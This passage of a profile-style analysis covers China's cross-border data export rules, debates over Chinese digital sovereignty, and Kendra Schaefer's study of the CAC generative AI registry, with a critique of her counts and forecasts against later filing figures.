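The new rules raised the threshold for an assessment to one million people. Most companies can now send non-sensitive information on fewer than 100,000 people without any of these procedures, and companies between the two thresholds can generally file a standard contract or get a certificate. With 300,000 loyalty members, the imaginary cosmetics chain would have needed an assessment under the old rules but would now need only the contract or certificate. According to Geopolitechs' *Recent U.S. 'data decoupling' rules stirs public debate in China*, applications for assessments fell by about 60 percent and contract filings by about half.

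Companies told Trivium that the change was great but "still not super clear". Sacks, Zeng and Webster (2024), in *Moving Data, Moving Target*, also found that the rules eased many restrictions while keeping the CAC's authority over high-risk areas. The main difficulty is "important data", a loosely defined category that always needs an assessment. One article requires companies to identify and declare any they hold, but exempts them from applying for an assessment unless a regulator has told them that their data is important. Sacks and colleagues found no official guidance settling which rule comes first.

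A year later, in CKGSB's *Cross-border data laws* (2025), Nunlist said the 2024 changes appeared to be a fairly direct response to business complaints. Small companies now had little to worry about, but Tesla still couldn't export the Chinese road data it wanted for training its self-driving system in America. The government had also let free-trade zones draw up "negative lists" of data that needs extra checks, so that everything else could leave freely. Beijing's zone then added new categories of car data to the national list, which made the zone stricter than the rest of the country. In April 2025, according to Cory, the CAC said a list from one zone would apply in the others.

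Schaefer's account of censorship only partly applies to data exports. In both cases officials issue a vague rule and companies have to guess what it means. But the state loses very little when a platform deletes too much, whereas a multinational that can't run its payroll or customer service may invest elsewhere. That difference probably explains why the CAC eased its rules on data exports.

### A seat at the table

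Schaefer sees the same concern for trade in Beijing's foreign policy on technology. Chinese scholars studied the European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, and used it as a model for China's own, partly so that China's rules wouldn't cut it off from global data flows. She sees "lots of room" for compromise on digital trade but none on domestic censorship.

She told Georgetown that China was "petrified of getting left out" of talks on international AI rules. China could use digital sovereignty to argue that other countries couldn't exclude it over what it did at home. She thought it would be a mistake to leave out a major AI power in any case. She summed up China's attitude as "You let us do us, go away," and rejected the idea that it wanted to impose its internet on everyone else.

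NBR, where she was a fellow, has published the opposite case. *China's Digital Ambitions* (de La Bruyère, Hoffman and colleagues, 2022) is subtitled "A Global Strategy to Supplant the Liberal Order". Cory, another nonresident fellow, wrote its chapter on global rules. In his 2026 testimony, he calls China's data policy a state-directed campaign that works abroad "through norm-setting and institution-building". His best evidence is the World Data Organization, which China launched in Beijing in March 2026 with more than 200 members from over 40 countries. He also points to a Chinese standards committee whose 2025 priorities included leading the development of international standards.

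Cory admits that the new organisation can't make binding rules and may come to nothing. He also argues that the Chinese model can spread without China deliberately exporting it, because other countries copy it. Nunlist mentions that Vietnam has passed a data security law very similar to China's, and suspects that Beijing is happy to be a pioneer.

Schaefer and Cory disagree partly because she was mostly talking about censorship and political systems, while his examples concern data and technical standards. She also limited her claim about the seat at the table to the near term. Still, she said that China was "not really" interested in growing its influence in the long run, which is hard to reconcile with a new world body in Beijing. China also does not always leave other countries' websites alone, as she knew from the airline dispute over Taiwan.

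### Who pays for the analysis

Trivium China promises neutral analysis free of hype under the heading "Facts, not agendas". It sells to investors, companies and governments, all of whom have something at stake in China. The firm has written about an "inherent tension" in its business between charging for work and giving it away, which is about access rather than bias.

Nobody seems to have documented a client changing one of Schaefer's conclusions, so any outside influence can only be inferred from incentives, which conflict. A multinational that has decided to stay in China may like to hear that the rules are manageable, but an investor who hears only that will lose money. A firm with staff in Beijing and Shanghai has reasons to be careful about what it publishes, and any adviser on regulation does better when regulation is complicated. Schaefer's view that China will compromise on digital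 trade suits multinational clients, but she could easily have reached it by reading the documents. She also publicly criticises Chinese censorship, which a firm anxious to please Beijing might discourage.

Her use of companies as sources deserves more caution. The companies that told Trivium the 2024 data rules were unclear may well have been clients, and a company that hires an adviser on data rules is more likely than most to be struggling with them. But Sacks and her co-authors found the same uncertainty by studying the legal text and surveying Chinese experts, which is good outside support for the claim. Tech Blips is harder to assess because only subscribers can read it.

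People who take a more negative view of Beijing also cite Trivium's work. Cory, a director at an advisory firm, quotes Nunlist on how the CAC and the new National Data Bureau divide their work, and calls his description the most precise available at the time.

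## The generative AI registry study and her role in the press, 2025 to 2026

Schaefer's 2025 study of Chinese AI, *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, is much easier to check than Tech Blips because she released its spreadsheet for free. Trivium China published the study in the spring, a few months after the Chinese start-up DeepSeek surprised foreign investors and officials with a language model that matched leading Western ones. Schaefer thought they were surprised because outsiders knew so little about the rest of the industry. As with social credit, the Chinese government had already published much of the information they needed. The CAC requires developers to register AI tools before offering them to the public, and anyone can read the records.

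### The CAC's two registers

The records come from two parallel systems. The older one began with 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that picks what people see in a feed. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, those rules created an algorithm registry, and rules on "deep synthesis" then amended it. Deep synthesis means using AI to generate text, images, voices or video, and the rules on it took effect in January 2023. Seven months later, the Interim Measures on generative AI added a second system for services such as chatbots.

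Both systems apply to tools that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Developers evidently take this to cover more than news apps and discussion forums, since IKEA registered a shopping assistant that compares products and sums up reviews. The law firm Han Kun (2026) explains that the deep synthesis rules require both the company that runs a service and the company that supplies its technology to register. The generative AI rules exempt companies that only do research or use a model internally.

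*Cybersecurity 2026*, by Fangda Partners lawyers Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), explains that a generative AI product needs one filing for its algorithm and another for the service. If an app only calls a model that someone else has already filed, its developer follows a simpler procedure and registers the app with a local branch of the CAC.

Schaefer gives the example of a face-swapping app whose developer uses another company's image model. The model's owner may have to file both the algorithm and the model. The app's developer may also have to file an algorithm and register the app locally. So a single app could account for four records.

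A live app has to display the name of its model and the filing or registration number, much as a website has to display its ICP number. The records are public, probably in part so that people can look up the number. The Cyberspace Administration of China moved the filing and registration systems to a single website on 9 November 2026, partly to make searching easier for companies and the public, according to its notice *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026). Schaefer sees the openness as a by-product of China's "rather heavy-handed governance" of the internet.

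### Building the spreadsheet

Schaefer, with research support from Ruby Qiu, collected the records the CAC had released up to April 2025. Each row gives a tool's name, owner, province and approval date, in Chinese and machine translation, and some rows also include a short description. She called the entries "generative algorithmic tools", or GATs, for want of a better term. They range from DeepSeek's models to a program that makes product photos for online shops.

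She counted 3,739 tools, 3,234 of them in the deep synthesis records and 505 in the generative AI records. The records listed 2,353 different owner names, which she rounded down to about 2,000 companies because large groups often register tools through several subsidiaries.

The official records don't include a tool's industry or its owner's ties to the state, so Schaefer added both. She had DeepSeek's model assign each tool to one industry category and checked 500 of the results by hand. She says the model did "fairly well" but gives no error rate. To find state ties, she ran batches of queries against Chinese state databases and verified only a sample of the results. She called her findings preliminary, marked some figures as rough estimates and asked readers to send corrections.

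She also warned that the total probably included a few duplicates, but given the dual filing rule, there may be hundreds. Pengcheng Mind, a model from a state laboratory, appears in her report with two registration numbers in different formats, apparently one from each system. If all 505 generative AI entries also appeared in the deep synthesis records, the true total would be closer to 3,200.

The figure of 505 probably isn't a count of models. According to CGTN's *346 generative AI services registered with China's cyber authority* (2025), the CAC had accepted 346 filings by the end of March. The other 159 entries were probably mostly apps that had gone through the lighter local procedure.

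### What the counts can show

Alibaba and its affiliates had 66 entries, more than any other company, while DeepSeek had three. Alibaba's entries included a customer service chatbot for its shopping site Tmall, a tool that writes up the minutes of video calls and an algorithm that generates dance videos. NetEase, a large internet company, had 37 entries, though Schaefer knew of nothing especially revolutionary among them. A company with many apps needs many registrations, so the count mostly reflects the size of its product range.

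To find the more serious developers, Schaefer looked for tools that other businesses could build on through an API. That left 1,104 tools from about 650 companies. The filter is sensible but rough, since a company can sell a mediocre voice generator to other businesses. She also suspected that most of the 971 records containing the words "large model" were lightly adjusted copies of a few well-known models, such as DeepSeek's, Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama.

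DeepSeek classified 1,114 of the tools as multimedia and 939 as general-purpose. These two categories, which Schaefer called foundational, made up 54 percent of the total. She concluded that Chinese companies were still competing mainly over core technology and had not yet moved on to particular industries.

This is the weakest step in her report. Her multimedia category includes face-swapping, noise reduction and voice-changing apps, which apply core technology. Only 1,104 tools passed her API filter, so at least 949 of the 2,053 that she calls foundational did not, which also counts against her conclusion. The move to applications may well have been further along than she thought.

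Among particular industries, education had the most tools, with 222, followed by health with 203. Schaefer thought companies hurt by the 2021 tutoring ban were reinventing themselves as AI firms, and some were selling language practice apps. Health had attracted more of the well-known companies, including Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. She was surprised to find only 11 tools for agriculture, given the size of the market.

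About 22 percent of the tools, or 834, belonged to owners with state ties. Her definition of state ties includes companies in which a state investment fund holds a small stake, though she counted Huawei and ByteDance as private. She was unimpressed by most of the large state-owned enterprises. PetroChina, for example, had help with its oil and gas model from China Mobile, Huawei and the speech technology company iFlyTek. She rated state research laboratories much more highly, especially the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which had at least 30 entries.

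Her figures for the three state telecoms companies are inconsistent. She gives a total of 75, but her counts of 41 for China Mobile, 38 for China Telecom and six for China Unicom add up to 85. The total would be right if China Telecom had 28, but any of the numbers could be wrong.

Schaefer found only 13 foreign multinationals in the registry, with 19 entries between them, or 0.5 percent of all entries. Twelve had registered only consumer tools, mostly to add AI to something they already sold. The other, the Australian design company Canva, also offered its image generator to businesses. Schaefer blamed the low number on Beijing's barriers and the political risk companies face at home.

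Apple has since followed the same pattern. A July 2026 official notice listed its Apple Intelligence among seven AI services for phones (Sina Tech, *关于发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告*, 2026).

### Was DeepSeek inevitable?

Schaefer concluded that DeepSeek was "more of an inevitability than an anomaly". She saw a crowded industry, with new competitors arriving every month. She also argued that fierce competition at home had already produced Chinese companies that did well abroad, such as TikTok, Temu and SHEIN.

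The registry is good evidence against the idea that DeepSeek came out of nowhere, but much weaker evidence that something like it was bound to happen. If most of the "large models" were adjusted copies of existing models, as Schaefer suspected, then far fewer than 971 companies could build a new one from scratch. TikTok, Temu and SHEIN are all successes, so to know how often fierce competition produces a global winner, we'd also need to look at the Chinese industries where it didn't.

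Her timing is also a problem, because she took her count about three months after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, which gave other companies a new reason to enter the field. The state of the field before the release is a fairer test. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives figures that imply 302 filed services and 105 registered apps at the end of 2024. The field was already crowded then, so her more modest claim holds up. To show that a breakthrough was likely, she would have needed evidence about researchers, chips and money, which the registry doesn't contain.

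### A second look at the registry

Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab later examined more than 6,000 registry records, up to November 2025, for the publication ChinaTalk. *China's AI Landscape* credits Trivium's report as its inspiration, and one of its two datasets is based partly on Trivium's earlier work, so it isn't a fully independent check.

Schaefer and Qian agree that private companies lead and that development is concentrated in Beijing, Guangdong, Shanghai, Zhejiang and Jiangsu. Schaefer put the five places' combined share at nearly 80 percent and Qian at just over 80. Beijing alone had 28 percent of Schaefer's entries. The Beijing Municipal Government put the city's share of filed models at 30 percent in *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026).

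However, Qian found a reason to distrust the geographic distribution of registrations, which partly reflects local subsidies. Dozens of cities in these places pay developers a one-time reward of RMB 500,000 to RMB 5 million per filing. Xuhui, a district of Shanghai, raised its reward from RMB 2 million to RMB 5 million between 2023 and 2025.

Qian also points out that the registry generally tracks model families and misses new versions. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 appear as one entry, so a company can do years of important work without adding to its count. The registry also omits military research, tools for internal use and overseas services. Approval usually takes two to five months, so the registry's dates are a poor guide to when a developer finished a model.

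The counts depend heavily on which records are included. Qian found three models from China Mobile and five from China Telecom in the generative AI records. Schaefer, who also counted the deep synthesis records, found 41 and 38.

Schaefer saw big companies duplicating each other's work because none wanted to depend on a rival's technology, while Qian saw more specialisation, with Alibaba concentrating on shopping, Tencent on entertainment and the smaller start-ups on general models or a few industries such as health and finance. Both could be true, since a company can build its own model and then use it mostly in its own apps. But the Alibaba tools Schaefer lists, for Tmall, food delivery and office work, suggest that specialisation had already started by the time she wrote.

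### How her forecasts have done

Schaefer expected thousands more tools within a year, based on a pace of 250 to 300 a month. If she and Qian counted in roughly the same way, the pace between April and November 2025 was about 320 a month, slightly faster than she had estimated.

She also expected a few model makers to pull ahead and everyone else to build applications on top of their work. In the registry, this would mean fewer new foundational tools and an "explosion" of tools for particular industries. The CAC's regular notices separate services that complete a national filing, which include new and adjusted models, from apps that call a filed model and register locally. The notices don't sort either group by industry.

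The table combines MLex's figures for 2025 with those in Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The row for January to June 2026 is the difference between the published totals.

| Period | New national filings | New app registrations |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 446 | 330 |
| January to June 2026 | 240 | 163 |
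| July and August 2026 | 124 | 133 |
| September and October 2026 | 133 | 224 |
| Total at 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

September and October 2025 saw only 35 new app registrations and 73 new filings, according to GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office* (2025). App registrations overtook filings in the summer of 2026 and then exceeded them by a wide margin. The surge in applications that Schaefer predicted seems to have come about a year and a half after she wrote.

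The slowdown in models hasn't continued in these totals, as developers completed more filings in the first ten months of 2026 than in all of 2025. Many of these filings may be for adjusted copies of existing models or models for one industry, so the number of companies building models from scratch could still be falling. Qian found that the leading developers had made fewer new filings in 2025 and thought this probably reflected consolidation, but they may also have been busy updating models they had already filed.

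MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026* puts the number of companies founded in those six months at 55,000. Consolidation is still possible, because thousands of start-ups can depend on the same few models. Every live app has to name the model behind it, so a researcher could test this fairly directly by counting how many apps use DeepSeek, Qwen or another model.

Financial estimates for 2025 are evidence against her forecast. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, estimated that China's AI industry grew by 40 percent that year, to more than RMB 1.2 trillion. Applications grew by 22 percent, while models and their supporting software grew by 189 percent from a very small base. *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a trade digest from the 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心, reports these figures. They imply that applications' share of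 the industry fell from about 63 percent to 55 percent. But the estimate covers all kinds of AI and ends before the surge in app registrations, so her forecast may have been early.

### Explaining the registry and the trade war

Schaefer discussed the study in a 2025 Sinica Podcast interview, *Seeking the Next DeepSeek*. The host asked her how the CAC sorts AI tools, what a company's number of registrations means and why education and health had so many. They also talked about how multinationals deal with Chinese technology rules and what the data leaves out. She had previously talked about algorithm registration on Sinica in March 2023, with the legal scholar Jeremy Daum.

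Around June 2025 she appeared on Trivium China's podcast to discuss American technology controls and the collapse of the US-China trade truce reached in Geneva. Andrew Polk hosted, and Ether Yin, the firm's head of policy research, joined them. The controls were outside her usual subject because the US government writes them, but Trivium's clients have to deal with both governments.

Trivium introduced her there as its head of tech policy, her most recent title that can be dated. Sinica called her the partner who leads the firm's technology practice. It isn't clear which Trivium office she works from.
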